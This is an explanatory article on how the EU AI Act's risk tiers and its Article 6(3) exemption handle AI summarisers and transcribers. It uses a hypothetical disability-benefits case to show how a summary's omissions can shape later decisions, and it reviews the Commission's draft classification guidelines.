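# How low-risk AI outputs come to shape high-stakes decisions

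## Risk tiers and the assumption that tasks stay separate

Many laws and company policies sort artificial intelligence (AI) systems into risk tiers, which set the duties for each system according to the use its maker intends. In the European Union, a tool that works out who qualifies for unemployment benefit falls into a high tier, which requires testing, documentation and human oversight. A tool that transcribes speech, summarises reports or sorts the post usually falls into a low tier with few duties. But officials file summaries, doctors copy old notes into new ones, and lawyers quote transcripts, so the output of a low-tier tool can reach someone deciding on treatment, benefits, asylum, prosecution or payment, sometimes months after the tool ran.

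### Why the law looks at use

The same language model can plan a dinner menu and summarize a disability claim. A mistake in the menu spoils an evening, while a mistake in the summary can deprive someone of their income. Because the technology is identical in both cases, a regulator cannot judge the likely harm from the technology alone. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and both depend heavily on where people use a system. The Act also takes the technology itself into account. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, describes a separate track on which the Act regulates general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, by their capabilities.

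The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. At the highest level, the Act bans nine practices, including social scoring. High-risk systems are the next level down and must meet strict requirements. Limited-risk systems mostly have transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine, and minimal-risk systems have almost no duties. The Commission believes most AI systems pose limited or no risk.

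Under the Act, a system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or helps keep one safe. It can also be high-risk because its use appears in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The list covers only particular uses within these areas, such as evaluating whether a person is eligible for public assistance.

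High-risk systems carry far more obligations than low-risk ones. The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, test its accuracy, write technical documentation, and design it to keep logs and allow human oversight. Before selling it, the developer must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the requirements, and in most Annex III cases must enter it in an EU database. An organisation that uses the system must follow the instructions, have competent people oversee it, and keep the logs. Almost none of this is required for a summariser in a low tier, though a careful company may do some of it anyway. If the summariser serves a use listed in Annex III and is kept out of the high-risk class only by an exemption for limited tasks, its developer must still document why the exemption applies and enter the tool in the EU database.

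The duties for Annex III systems will not apply until 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than first planned. Legislators moved the date through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, citing delays in technical standards and national supervisory arrangements.

### Provider, deployer and intended purpose

The definitions in *Article 3*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy of the Act as amended in 2026, divide responsibility between two main parties. The provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority in the course of its work. A software company that sells a transcription tool is a provider, and the benefits office that buys it is a deployer.

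The provider also defines the system's intended purpose, meaning the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as set out in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. According to the European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), intended purpose alone determines whether a system falls under Annex III. Adding a human reviewer does not take a system off that list. Before the system reaches the market, the provider itself judges whether it falls under Annex III, and national market surveillance authorities can check that judgement.

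The concept of "intended purpose" comes from product safety law, and Bertuzzi (2025) pointed out in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden* that it fits awkwardly with general-purpose tools. Some providers were already trying to reduce their exposure by excluding high-risk uses in their usage policies. The European Commission has since tried to prevent this. Under its draft, a disclaimer in the terms of service does not protect a provider whose advertising and examples promote the excluded use, and a tool marketed as suitable for every use counts as intended for high-risk uses too.

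### What speaks for sorting by use

The arrangement is proportionate and predictable. Annex III is a closed list, which the European Commission defends as a way to spare most systems in the eight areas a burden they do not warrant. A provider can compare its product with the list before launch and get an answer that holds in every member state. Legislators have also kept narrowing the high-risk class where they thought it reached too far. The European Union's 2026 amendment narrowed what counts as a safety component, excluding functions that serve only convenience or user assistance.

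Regulating every tool whose output might one day matter to someone would cover spell-checkers, search boxes and most office software, since nearly any text can end up in a court file. A provider cannot trace all the later readers of a document, and a duty to try would fall hardest on small firms. The Act also lets authorities reclassify a system and fine a provider that misclassified it to escape the rules. The Commission reviews the Act's list of high-risk uses every year and can add to it. The draft guidelines treat AI components that work together towards a listed use as one system, so a provider cannot escape the rules by splitting a high-risk product into harmless-looking parts.

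Still, the method assumes that a tool assessed for one task will affect only that task. No article of the Act states this assumption, but it follows from judging a system before sale by the purpose its provider describes, and it shows in some of the European Commission's draft examples. The Commission's *Essential Services* page excludes from the high-risk class systems that banks use to divide customers into groups, "even though their outputs may be used further downstream", because the grouping is an earlier step. The draft guidelines also keep a fraud detector outside the credit-scoring category, even if a lender later feeds its output into a credit assessment. The Commission is more careful with a tool that identifies people in need of preventive care, which escapes the class only if nobody uses its outputs to influence who gets the care. The Commission knows that outputs can be reused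 in other decisions, but it accounts for this in only some of its examples.

### A benefits interview, from the first question to the appeal

A hypothetical case shows where the assumption is weak. Marta applies to her city for a disability allowance. The benefits office has bought a tool that transcribes and summarises interviews, which is the purpose the provider sells it for.

In an interview, a case handler asks Marta about stairs. Marta answers that on a good day she can climb to her flat, but then spends the next two days in bed. The transcription tool records this correctly. At this stage, the provider is responsible for how the tool works and for the risk tier it chose, the office for deciding to use the tool, and the handler for the questions. Someone who has only the transcript cannot hear Marta hesitate or see how she got out of the chair.

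The tool then condenses forty minutes of talk into a page. The entry under "Mobility" is "Applicant can climb the stairs to her flat." The handler looks the page over, recognises the conversation and approves it, which makes the handler responsible for the text and turns a machine draft into an official note. The note omits the two days in bed, and its readers cannot tell that anything is missing because a summary doesn't show where something was left out.

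The records system files the page as an interview note under the handler's name, so readers can no longer see that software wrote it. The system deletes the audio after thirty days and the transcript after ninety, which leaves readers nothing to compare the note with. The records department is responsible for this schedule and drew it up to protect privacy and save storage, probably without considering appeals.

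Five weeks and some sixty interviews later, the same handler decides the claim. The handler could in principle remember Marta, but in practice relies on the page, enters "no significant limitation" for mobility and refuses the allowance. The tool made no recommendation, and the decision is the handler's own. The refusal letter gives as a reason that Marta "stated that she can climb stairs". The tool wrote that sentence, but it now appears as Marta's testimony, and readers of the letter cannot see where the wording came from.

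Marta appeals, and after four months an appeals officer who has never met her opens the file. The officer is somewhat reassured that the interview note and the refusal letter agree, although the letter only repeats the note. Short of time, the officer pastes the appeal and the note into the summarising tool and asks for contradictions. The tool lists one: Marta now writes that she cannot manage stairs regularly, whereas earlier she could. The officer is responsible for the outcome of the appeal but has no way left to find out that Marta gave the same account both times.

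Until that last request, everyone had used the tool as its provider described. The story is also legally plausible, because the European Commission's draft examples include almost the same tool, a system that transcribes and summarises a conversation about benefits for use in the eligibility decision. The examples exempt it from the high-risk class, through an exception known as the filter, as long as the case handler is present and can check the summary, and both were true in Marta's case.

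### Three routes from a minor output to a major decision

Marta's file contains three separate problems, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

The appeals officer relied on a note that had been in the file for months. A law built around AI systems doesn't easily cover this reuse of a stored output, because nobody needs to run a system for it to happen. If an outside tribunal had heard the appeal and read the note, it would have used a document rather than an AI system, so on the plain wording of the definitions it would be neither a provider nor a deployer. Delay also makes the note harder to check, since in the first month anyone could have played back the recording.

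The handler's refusal is an example of a supporting output swaying the decision it was meant to support. The tool did its advertised job for its intended user, so the dispute is about how much it influenced the decision. The Act's test is material influence, meaning an effect on the substance of a decision and thereby on its outcome. One side can argue that the handler was free to disregard the page. The other can reply that the page was nearly all the handler had to go on, and that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, affects people who believe they are deciding freely.

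Searching for contradictions was a new use of the tool itself. The Act covers this route, at least on paper. The European Commission reminds deployers that they can take on the duties of a provider if they change a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. It is harder to say whether one hurried officer who pastes in two texts has changed the purpose of the office's system. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on the article that covers such changes.

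### Scope creep

Reusing a stored output and putting a tool to a new use are both forms of scope creep, in which a tool or its output spreads beyond its assessed use. Scholars usually call this function creep. Bert-Jaap Koops's *The concept of function creep* (2021) defines it as a change in what a system that processes data is properly there to do, and calls this change "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable". In other words, the system starts doing a different kind of thing, the change looks like more of the same, and people who would have had reason to object never get the chance.

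That last part separates creep from ordinary innovation. New functions are common and often welcome. For Koops, function creep is a change in kind that people have not properly acknowledged as one and therefore have not discussed. Suppose the benefits office had announced that it would use its summariser to look for contradictions in appeals, tested it for that purpose and invited comments. The plan might still have been a bad one, but it would not have been creep. Under this definition, a new function can be creep whether or not it does harm.

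Real cases are less clear-cut. Eurodac began as the EU's fingerprint database for asylum applications. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes how a 2024 regulation completed its change into a multipurpose system linked to databases that had once been separate. Each extension went through a public legislative process, so if Eurodac changed "imperceptibly" at all, it was only through the combined effect of these steps.

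An essay from the AI Now Institute, a research organisation in New York, objects that definitions like Koops's make creep look like an exception. It argues that the capacity to take on new functions is a core feature of algorithmic systems, and that regulators should expect repurposing. If that is right, a classification fixed before sale starts to go out of date as soon as customers discover other uses for the product. But the argument is about what such systems make possible, and it does not establish how often offices like Marta's repurpose their tools.

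Neither account covers the handler's refusal. The tool was still doing the same task when the handler read the page and turned Marta down, so a rule that applies only when a tool's purpose changes would not have been triggered.

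## How the EU AI Act exempts limited tasks

Article 6(3) of the AI Act can keep a tool like the one in Marta's case out of the high-risk class. It applies only to Annex III systems, so it does not exempt software that is high-risk under the product rules.

### The test in order

The provider first checks whether its system's intended purpose is listed in Annex III. If it is not, the system needs no exemption or registration under these rules. If it is, the provider checks whether the system meets at least one of four conditions. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, contains the wording of the conditions, and ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 53 Supplementing human activity and pattern recognition* gives examples of each. Courts use recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law, to interpret its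 articles, but a recital cannot override an article.

The first condition covers a "narrow procedural task", such as turning unstructured data into structured data, sorting incoming documents into categories or finding duplicates among many applications. Legislators considered these tasks so limited that doing them in a sensitive setting adds no risk. That is easy to accept for a duplicate finder if a clerk looks at both applications before closing one, but harder if an application is closed without anyone checking.

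The second condition covers a system that improves the result of work a person has already finished. The recital's example is software that gives a drafted document a more professional tone. Software that polishes a note written by a case handler meets the condition, but software that drafts the note for the case handler to approve does not.

The third condition covers systems that detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them. A school could use one to check whether a teacher has departed from their usual grading. The human assessment must come first, and the system must not be meant to replace or influence it "without proper human review". The rule therefore allows a teacher to look at the flagged papers again and change a grade.

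The fourth condition, the preparatory task, matters most for summaries and transcripts. It covers work done before an assessment that falls under Annex III. The recital's examples are translating initial documents and "smart solutions for file handling", which include indexing, searching, linking data to other sources, and processing text and speech. Summarising is not listed, but "text and speech processing" is broad enough that a provider could argue it includes summarising.

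Finally, the provider must check whether the system profiles people, because a system that does is always high-risk, whichever condition it meets. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their health, behaviour or performance at work. Transcribing Marta's interview processes personal data without evaluating anyone. A version of the tool that rated applicants' mobility from one to five would be profiling them and could not use the filter. A summary that reduces a forty-minute interview to one line about stairs is harder to classify, and a provider will tend to decide that it isn't profiling.

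### Material influence

The four conditions reflect a general test, under which an Annex III system is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". Under the recital, material influence includes an effect on the substance and outcome of any decision, "whether human or automated", so a provider cannot argue that its tool has no influence simply because a person makes the final decision.

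The Act does not make clear how the general test relates to the conditions. Under Article 6(3), the exemption "shall apply where any of the following conditions is fulfilled". Taken literally, this means a provider that meets one condition qualifies without having to assess how much its system's output affects decisions. In the recital's more cautious wording, a lack of material influence "could include" situations in which a condition is met. On that reading, the conditions are signs of low influence, and strong evidence of actual influence could outweigh them. Marta's summariser might qualify under the literal reading but not the cautious one, given how much the handler relied on it. The article's wording supports the literal reading, but the cautious one better fits the exemption's purpose, which is to spare systems that do little harm.

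The recital's reasoning on preparatory tasks also has a gap. A task's place in the sequence does not determine its effect, yet the recital treats being "only preparatory" as the reason a task has very little possible impact on the assessment. If a translation tool renders "detained" as "questioned" in an asylum applicant's statement, the mistake comes well before the assessment but may still decide it. One could reply that such a tool was never "only" preparatory, but then the provider has to know the tool's effect on decisions before it can tell whether the condition applies.

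All four conditions for the exemption depend on what the system is intended to do, and the provider applies them before any customer has used the product. At that point, it usually won't know how heavily case handlers will rely on the output.

The Act requires the European Commission to delete a condition for exemption if there is "concrete and reliable evidence" that doing so is necessary to maintain the level of protection. The Commission may also add or modify conditions if there is similar evidence that some Annex III systems pose no significant risk. No change may lower the overall level of protection.

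### How the filter arose

The Commission's April 2021 proposal treated every system with a listed use as high-risk. The Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament both had to agree on the law. Each wanted an exception, but they drafted it differently.

The Council's position, adopted in December 2022, would have excluded systems whose output was "purely accessory in respect of the relevant action or decision to be taken". Under Parliament's version, from June 2023, a listed system would have been high-risk only if it posed a "significant risk" to health, safety or fundamental rights. A provider that saw no such risk would have had to notify a national authority, which would then have had three months to respond. The final text contains both the Council's criterion (the output's role in a decision) and Parliament's (the possible harm).

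In September 2023, 118 organisations, including Access Now, the consumer federation BEUC and European Digital Rights, objected in a joint statement that the company subject to the law would decide whether the law applied to it (AlgorithmWatch, *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act*, 2023). Amnesty International's *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act*, the version with all the signatures, predicts legal uncertainty, different interpretations across member states, and authorities without the resources to check providers' self-assessments. It also predicts that unscrupulous developers would gain an advantage over responsible ones. The organisations asked legislators to restore the Commission's original rule.

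According to Digital Watch's *EU's AI Act*, Parliament's legal office also criticised the exemptions, but the leading members of Parliament kept the filter-based approach. After Euractiv, a news outlet covering EU affairs, reported on a legal opinion, a member of the public asked to see it. In its reply, included in Schmalenberger (2023), *The EU Parliament's legal office opinion on high-risk classification 'filters'*, Parliament said its Legal Service had issued no formal opinion on the matter. The Legal Service had written an informal "non-paper" on Articles 6 and 7 and Annex III, dated 13 October 2023, which Parliament then published.

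Supporters of the filter argued mainly that it made regulation proportionate. CCIA Europe's *Towards a balanced and future-proof AI Act* (2023), a position paper from a technology industry association, urged negotiators to maintain a risk-based approach so that innovation could thrive. Industry had an obvious interest in this argument, but it has some merit. Without a filter, a duplicate finder sold for processing benefit claims could need the same conformity assessment as a system that scores the claimants. The legal scholar Bertolini and colleagues, writing about the finished Act, note that treating a system as high-risk whenever in doubt would be very burdensome. The argument is strong for software that corrects tone, but weaker for software that selects which parts of an interview a case handler will read.

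Negotiators reached a compromise in October 2023. A note from the Council of the EU (2023) described the principle that Annex III systems are high-risk by default "unless they exceptionally do not pose a significant risk". Morgan Lewis' *European Trilogue Session on EU AI Act Concludes with Questions Remaining* (2023) reported on 26 October that the institutions had agreed on the wording of Article 6 but that other issues were still open. The Council of the EU's *Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to agreement* (2024) also dates the agreement on classification to the first four rounds of talks, before the final round in December.

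The critics gained something from the compromise, because four conditions and a ban on profiling leave providers less discretion than a bare "significant risk" test would have. But on their central complaint, they ended up worse off than under Parliament's draft, because the compromise dropped the three-month review by an authority and lets providers decide alone. A scholarly commentary from Verfassungsblog (2024), a blog on constitutional law, called the exceptions somewhat disappointing because they could let dangerous systems escape regulation. Neither that warning nor the statement's predictions can be tested until the rules on Annex III systems take effect.

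### What an exempted provider still has to do

An exempted provider must register the tool in the EU database. It must also finish its written assessment before the system goes on the market or into service, and give it to a national authority on request. The Act does not require anyone to approve the assessment first.

As a deployer, Marta's benefits office still has one general duty, which it shares with every organisation that uses AI at work. It must take measures to support its staff's AI literacy. Legislators softened this duty in 2026, so employers no longer have to ensure that staff have a sufficient level of knowledge.

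People affected by a decision lose more, because the right to an explanation in Article 86 does not cover exempted systems. That right applies when a deployer bases a decision with legal effects on the output of a high-risk Annex III system. The person concerned can demand an explanation of the system's role if they think the decision harms their health, safety or rights. Marta could still ask for reasons under other laws, and anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority. But people need to know that a tool was involved before they can complain, and nothing in Marta's refusal letter indicated that one was.

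### What the authorities can do

Under Article 80, an authority that has "sufficient reason" to think a provider has wrongly classified a system as not high-risk evaluates it against the conditions of Article 6(3) and the Commission's guidelines. If the authority finds the system high-risk, it orders the provider to comply with the high-risk rules and can set a deadline. The provider has to correct every copy it has made available anywhere in the EU. If the provider fails to act, the authority can restrict the system or have it withdrawn.

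A provider faces a fine under this article if it misses the deadline or if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules. Sparing providers that make an honest mistake and fix it in time is fair, but it also leaves them with fairly little to lose from an optimistic self-assessment, because if caught they will probably only have to do what the law required in the first place. Proving that a company meant to avoid the rules will be difficult when it can produce a plausible memo about preparatory tasks.

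Article 99 sets the maximum fines. Providers of high-risk systems who breach their obligations can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for misleading an authority that has asked for information is €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, again whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms the lower figure applies, so a company with a turnover of €2 million would risk at most €60,000 for breaching a provider's obligations. Each member state decides how far to fine its own public bodies, which matters when an agency builds its own summariser and so becomes a provider.

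The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, supervises some tools in place of a national authority. Since the 2026 amendment, it has had sole authority, with some exceptions, over systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group develops both. For example, it would normally supervise a summariser from a company that also trains the underlying language model. If a national authority asks the AI Office to step in, the Office has four months to say whether it will use its powers.

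### The dispute over registration

An authority can only investigate systems it knows about, and the EU database is one place to find them. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed ending registration for exempted systems in the Digital Omnibus, its package to simplify digital rules. Both Parliament and the Council restored the requirement, according to A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The final law, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" but simplifies the information required.

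The change means providers no longer have to include in the entry a short summary of why they consider the system exempt, or a list of the member states where it is available. They must still give their name and contact details, the system's trade name, intended purpose and status, and the condition they rely on.

A journalist or claimants' organisation looking up a summariser will therefore learn that the provider considers it preparatory, but not why, nor whether it is on sale in their country. Authorities can still request the full assessment, but the public cannot look it up in the database. Leaving out the summary seems to save providers little work, since they have to write the assessment anyway and the summary was meant to be short. The obligation to register survived, however, and without it an exempted tool could have gone unnoticed until someone complained.

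Parliament adopted the agreed text on 16 June 2026 (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). It entered into force on 27 July (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026), six days before the high-risk rules would otherwise have started to apply.

### New dates, and tools already on the market

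The high-risk rules start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Commission had wanted the start to depend on whether standards and other support were ready, but legislators chose fixed dates. According to the European Parliament's research service, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the harmonised standards, on quality management. The filter that exempts limited tasks belongs to the same postponed part of the Act, so until December 2027 providers do not have to document why a tool is exempt.

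The sixteen-month delay can exempt tools already in use for much longer than sixteen months. Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system that is on the market before the rules start comes under them only if its design later changes significantly. The exception covers the whole type and model, so a provider that lawfully sells one copy of a high-risk Annex III system in November 2027 can still sell identical copies to new customers in 2029 without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change, but those used by private insurers or employers have no such deadline.

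The provider of an exempted tool must document its assessment before the tool goes on the market. A tool first sold in 2026 will already be on the market when this duty begins, so on the plain wording, its provider may never have to write the assessment. If an authority later concluded that the tool had been high-risk all along, the provider could argue that Article 111(2) protects it until the design changes or, if the tool was intended for public authorities, until August 2030.

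How long this protection lasts depends on what counts as a significant change. In its 2024 analysis, the Council of the EU thought it "highly unlikely" that a public authority's system would go four years without a substantial modification. If that is right, most older tools will lose their protection fairly soon, especially summarisers whose providers regularly replace the underlying language model. But providers now have a reason to describe each replacement as routine maintenance.

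## Summaries and transcripts under the Commission's draft guidelines

Article 6(3) is little help to a provider deciding whether its summariser counts as preparatory. The European Commission published draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 to help providers and authorities classify systems. The part on Annex III contains dozens of examples, many of them tools that summarise, transcribe or sort.

The Commission does not seem to have published the final guidelines as of late November 2026. It extended the deadline for comments from 23 June to 23 July, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor. Secure Privacy and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded report that the Commission plans to adopt the final text by the end of the year. Before that, it intends to consult the AI Board, where the member states sit. The final guidelines will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give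 an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But market surveillance authorities have to take them into account when they check a classification, so a provider that departs from an example will need a good written reason.

### How the Commission reads the exemption

The European Commission draws on both the literal and the cautious reading of Article 6(3). It rules out a separate test of risk, so a provider that meets a condition can use the exemption even if some risk remains. But it wants providers to interpret the conditions narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. It also wants them to interpret the conditions in light of the requirement that the system not materially influence the outcome, so influence still matters, but only in deciding what "procedural" or "preparatory" means.

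Human involvement also matters only indirectly, as evidence of what kind of task the system performs. A provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk class simply by requiring a person to approve its output, because oversight does not change what the system is for, and high-risk systems must have it anyway. If staff read and assess school applications while the software files them by grade, the staff's work helps to show that the software only files them.

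Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, software performs a narrow procedural task if it sorts documents into fixed folders, but not if it labels them "useful" or "less useful", scores them or ranks them, because that involves a value judgement. A tool for visa files may scan documents, convert them to text, file them and mark exact duplicates, as long as it does not filter out or hide any of them.

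To judge whether a task is preparatory, the Commission looks at the task's role in the process and how close it comes to the final decision. The output may inform an official's assessment if it is a general input, such as supplementary information, but not if it is a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case. The Commission gives the example of a tool that provides a benefits official with the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines. The Commission considers this task preparatory partly because the tool neither analyses nor evaluates the case at hand. This reasoning is hard to apply to an interview summary, because the summary is entirely about the case.

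The European Commission judges linked systems by what they do together. Modules that would each qualify for the exemption lose it if their combined configuration influences key aspects of a decision, and the same applies to AI agents that coordinate through linked actions. In one example, a statistical tool calculates overstay rates by travel route and season, and a simple non-AI rules engine applies the rates to named travellers. Neither is high-risk alone, but the combination is high-risk because it picks out individuals for extra screening at the border.

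A module linked to a high-risk system can stay exempt only if it is genuinely separable and its outputs do not materially influence an individual case. A summariser whose output goes to an automated eligibility tool would therefore have trouble staying exempt. The same summariser can be exempt if its output goes to a human official, even though the official may depend on the summary just as much.

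### What the Commission would exempt

In one of the benefits examples, a tool summarises the medical reports that a case handler relies on to decide whether to grant or deny healthcare benefits. The European Commission places the tool within Annex III but exempts it, because it only summarises and the handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. The exemption for interview summaries, which would cover the tool in Marta's case, has a weaker condition, because the handler must be able to check the summary but need not do so.

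The draft guidelines also exempt tools that translate benefit applications, on the ground that translation is an unavoidable step but not decisive for eligibility. But an unavoidable step seems likely to matter, since a handler who cannot read the original has only the translation.

The Commission's draft guidelines exempt a chatbot that answers case handlers' factual questions about an application, such as the applicant's age. A chatbot that answers their legal questions about whether a particular applicant qualifies is high-risk because its answers materially influence the decision, even though the handler remains responsible for it. Software that flags applications for possible irregularities or fraud is also high-risk because a flag can delay or suspend a claim, even though a human investigates every flag.

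For asylum interviews, the European Commission's draft guidelines exempt tools that transcribe, translate transcripts or produce "neutral summaries for the file". A neutral summary does not advise on next steps or suggest an outcome. A tool loses the exemption if it adds anything the applicant did not say, assesses credibility or links the statements to the legal framework. Language models sometimes invent details, and taken literally, the test would deny the exemption to a summariser that did so. But the provider applies the test to what it intends the tool to do, and no provider intends its tool to invent details. The Commission's examples of what loses the exemption do not include leaving out something the applicant said.

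A court's speech-to-text tool is outside Annex III. The Commission concedes that the transcripts may become evidence and that mistakes in them may affect fundamental rights, but it still considers this a recording tool, not one that helps a judge research and interpret the facts. Searching the transcript for when a topic came up also stays outside Annex III. The classification could change if an AI system then summarises or selects the key arguments.

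Here the Commission treats selecting as part of the judge's work, but not consistently. In another court example, a tool extracts the relevant facts from a claim and groups them by patterns that recur in similar cases. The tool could count as preparatory if it did nothing else. It is hard to see why picking out the relevant facts of a claim should be preparatory when picking out the key arguments of a hearing may not be.

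In criminal justice, the European Commission exempts a tool that collects and pre-sorts convictions, probation reports and other records before an officer assesses the risk of reoffending. The Commission doesn't specify how the tool sorts them. Sorting by date would be fairly harmless, but sorting by relevance would be hard to distinguish from the ranking that the Commission refuses to treat as procedural. A tool that transcribes police interviews and flags changes in tone does not count as a lie detector if it draws no conclusions about truthfulness, though the Commission warns that it might count as emotion recognition, which is a separate entry on the list of high-risk uses. Investigators can still use the flagged changes to draw their own conclusions about whether a suspect is telling the truth.

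Tools for the parties' lawyers are outside the category for courts because lawyers do not act on a court's behalf. A judge may therefore read an AI summary of the evidence in a lawyer's submission that would raise questions of classification if the court's own software had produced it. This difference is reasonable because the opposing side can attack a lawyer's summary and has an interest in doing so. The distinction is harder to justify for expert witnesses. A court-appointed expert may count as acting on the court's behalf, while one appointed by a party does not. If a doctor in each role summarised the same patient file with the same kind of software for the same trial, only the court's expert would be working in an area that the list may cover.

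### One interview tool, one function at a time

Suppose the provider of the tool in Marta's benefits office starts with transcription and adds a function with each release. The European Commission gives no benefits example for some of these functions, so a few of the answers rest on its asylum and visa examples.

The first release only transcribes speech. It is safely exempt, because the Commission exempts a benefits tool that both transcribes and summarises.

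The second release writes a one-page summary. It stays exempt as long as the person who decides the claim was at the interview and can check the summary. In many offices, one employee interviews and another decides, and then the Commission's stated reason for the exemption no longer applies. The provider could cite the example of the medical reports and add an instruction to the manual that the second employee review the transcript before deciding. But the Commission also says that a provider cannot exempt a system just by adding a requirement for human involvement, so it's unclear whether the instruction would be enough.

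The third release arranges the summary under fixed headings such as "Mobility" and "Self-care". Predefined categories are procedural, so this changes little.

The fourth release adds the legal provisions on disability allowances. If every handler gets the same list, the release is a general reference tool, which the Commission considers preparatory. If the software selects provisions based on what Marta said about stairs, it links her statements to the law. An asylum tool that did this would lose its exemption, and the software would also look much like the legal chatbot, so the provider would be wise to treat a version that selects provisions this way as high-risk.

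The fifth release compares the interview with earlier ones. The Commission allows an asylum tool to highlight verbatim differences between two statements, provided it does not assess what they mean for the applicant's credibility or recommend follow-up questions. By analogy, the benefits tool may show that Marta used different words in March and in August, but not label the difference a contradiction. The appeals officer in Marta's case asked for contradictions, and a tool that a provider sold for finding them would probably be high-risk.

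The sixth release shows the most important passages in bold. The text is unchanged, but the software now marks some passages as more useful than others, which the Commission does not accept as procedural. The preparatory condition is unlikely to help, because the Commission counts prioritising issues in a live asylum case as material influence. The tool has therefore very probably become high-risk, even though a handler can still read the passages that are not in bold. The second release was exempt, although it left the less important passages out of the summary entirely and a handler who had only the summary would not know they existed.

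A seventh release that suggested "no significant limitation" would fairly clearly be high-risk, because it would evaluate the individual case. If the provider sold the suggestion feature as a separate product but configured it to work with the summariser, the combined system would still be high-risk and the summariser would lose its own exemption.

Losing the exemption also affects what the office has to do. From 2 December 2027, certain deployers of high-risk Annex III systems must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start using a system. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission is taking comments on a template for these assessments until 15 January 2027. An office whose tool stays exempt does not have to do one, but the draft guidelines encourage buyers to check the EU database to see whether a provider relies on the exemption.

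### Whether a check makes a summary harmless

Both exemptions for summaries in benefits cases mention a person who can check the result, although the European Commission denies that human oversight alone can lower a system's risk class. The Commission could answer that that person's role only helps to show what kind of task the software performs. This answer works well enough for filing software but not for a summariser, which writes the same page whether or not anyone compares it with the source. The check can change only how much the page affects the decision. In the interview example, the Commission also writes that the summary "will be used to make a decision" on eligibility, and then calls it a supporting element that is not decisive. But an element that is not decisive can still materially influence a decision.

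The law firm Freshfields finds that the draft's examples consistently treat AI as high-risk where it materially influences decisions affecting people, such as those on access to jobs or benefits. That describes most of the draft, but it fits the exempt interview summariser only if the handler's chance to check the summary removes its influence.

In other areas, the European Commission has less confidence in the person making the final decision. In hiring, a tool that evaluates candidates is covered if it appreciably influences the process, even if it does not determine who gets the job. In the Commission's example of background-check software, human review is formally part of the process, but in practice the output heavily influences which candidates advance. The Commission also warns that when lie detectors are used at borders, overreliance and automation bias may sway the officer who makes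 the final decision. These tools evaluate people, and the background checks also profile them, so the Commission has other grounds for keeping them in the high-risk class. But automation bias is a tendency of the person reading the output, and the Commission gives no reason why it would affect people who read scores but not people who read summaries.

The best defence of the exemptions is that the reader still has the source and makes the judgement. Officials have long worked from notes and memos that other people condensed. A handler who sat through the interview remembers at least part of it and can correct a mistake, whereas a risk score may come from a calculation that no handler can reconstruct. Classifying every summariser as high-risk might also lead some offices to go back to hurried notes, with no transcript to check them against. And providers can determine before selling a product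 whether it restates a case or evaluates it.

This defence is convincing for a two-page letter that the handler has open next to the summary. It gets weaker as the source gets longer and more time passes after the interview. In the interview example, the Commission does not specify how long the handler must remain able to check. Marta's handler could check on the day of the interview, but the office had deleted the recording by the time of the decision five weeks later.

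One can argue against the exemptions that selecting information already involves evaluating it. Software that cuts forty minutes of talk to a page has to select what matters for the claim. When it kept the stairs and left out the two days in bed, it in effect assessed Marta's mobility, without a score or label that would have attracted attention. The European Commission accepts this reasoning for filing software. In its asylum example, such software is exempt only if it omits no items, and a summary always omits something.

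The handler's check is also weakest for omissions, where it is needed most. A handler can compare each sentence of the summary with the transcript fairly quickly, and will catch a wrong date or an invented diagnosis. Finding omissions means reading the whole transcript. The exemption therefore depends on a review that, done thoroughly, would take up most of the time the tool was bought to save. This undermines the idea that a tool is harmless because it only restates what was said. It does not prove that every summary belongs in the high-risk class, since many omissions are trivial and a handler may well remember the serious ones. Experiments would be needed to show how many errors and omissions reviewers actually catch, and the Commission cites none in these examples.

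### Responses to the consultation

CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance* reports a related criticism from the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe (CDT Europe), a digital rights organisation, which told the Commission that some examples wrongly suggest that human oversight can take a system out of the high-risk class. CDT Europe wants the guidelines to emphasise automation bias more, and it argues that a system that materially influences decisions should stay in the class even if it appears to meet one of the four conditions.

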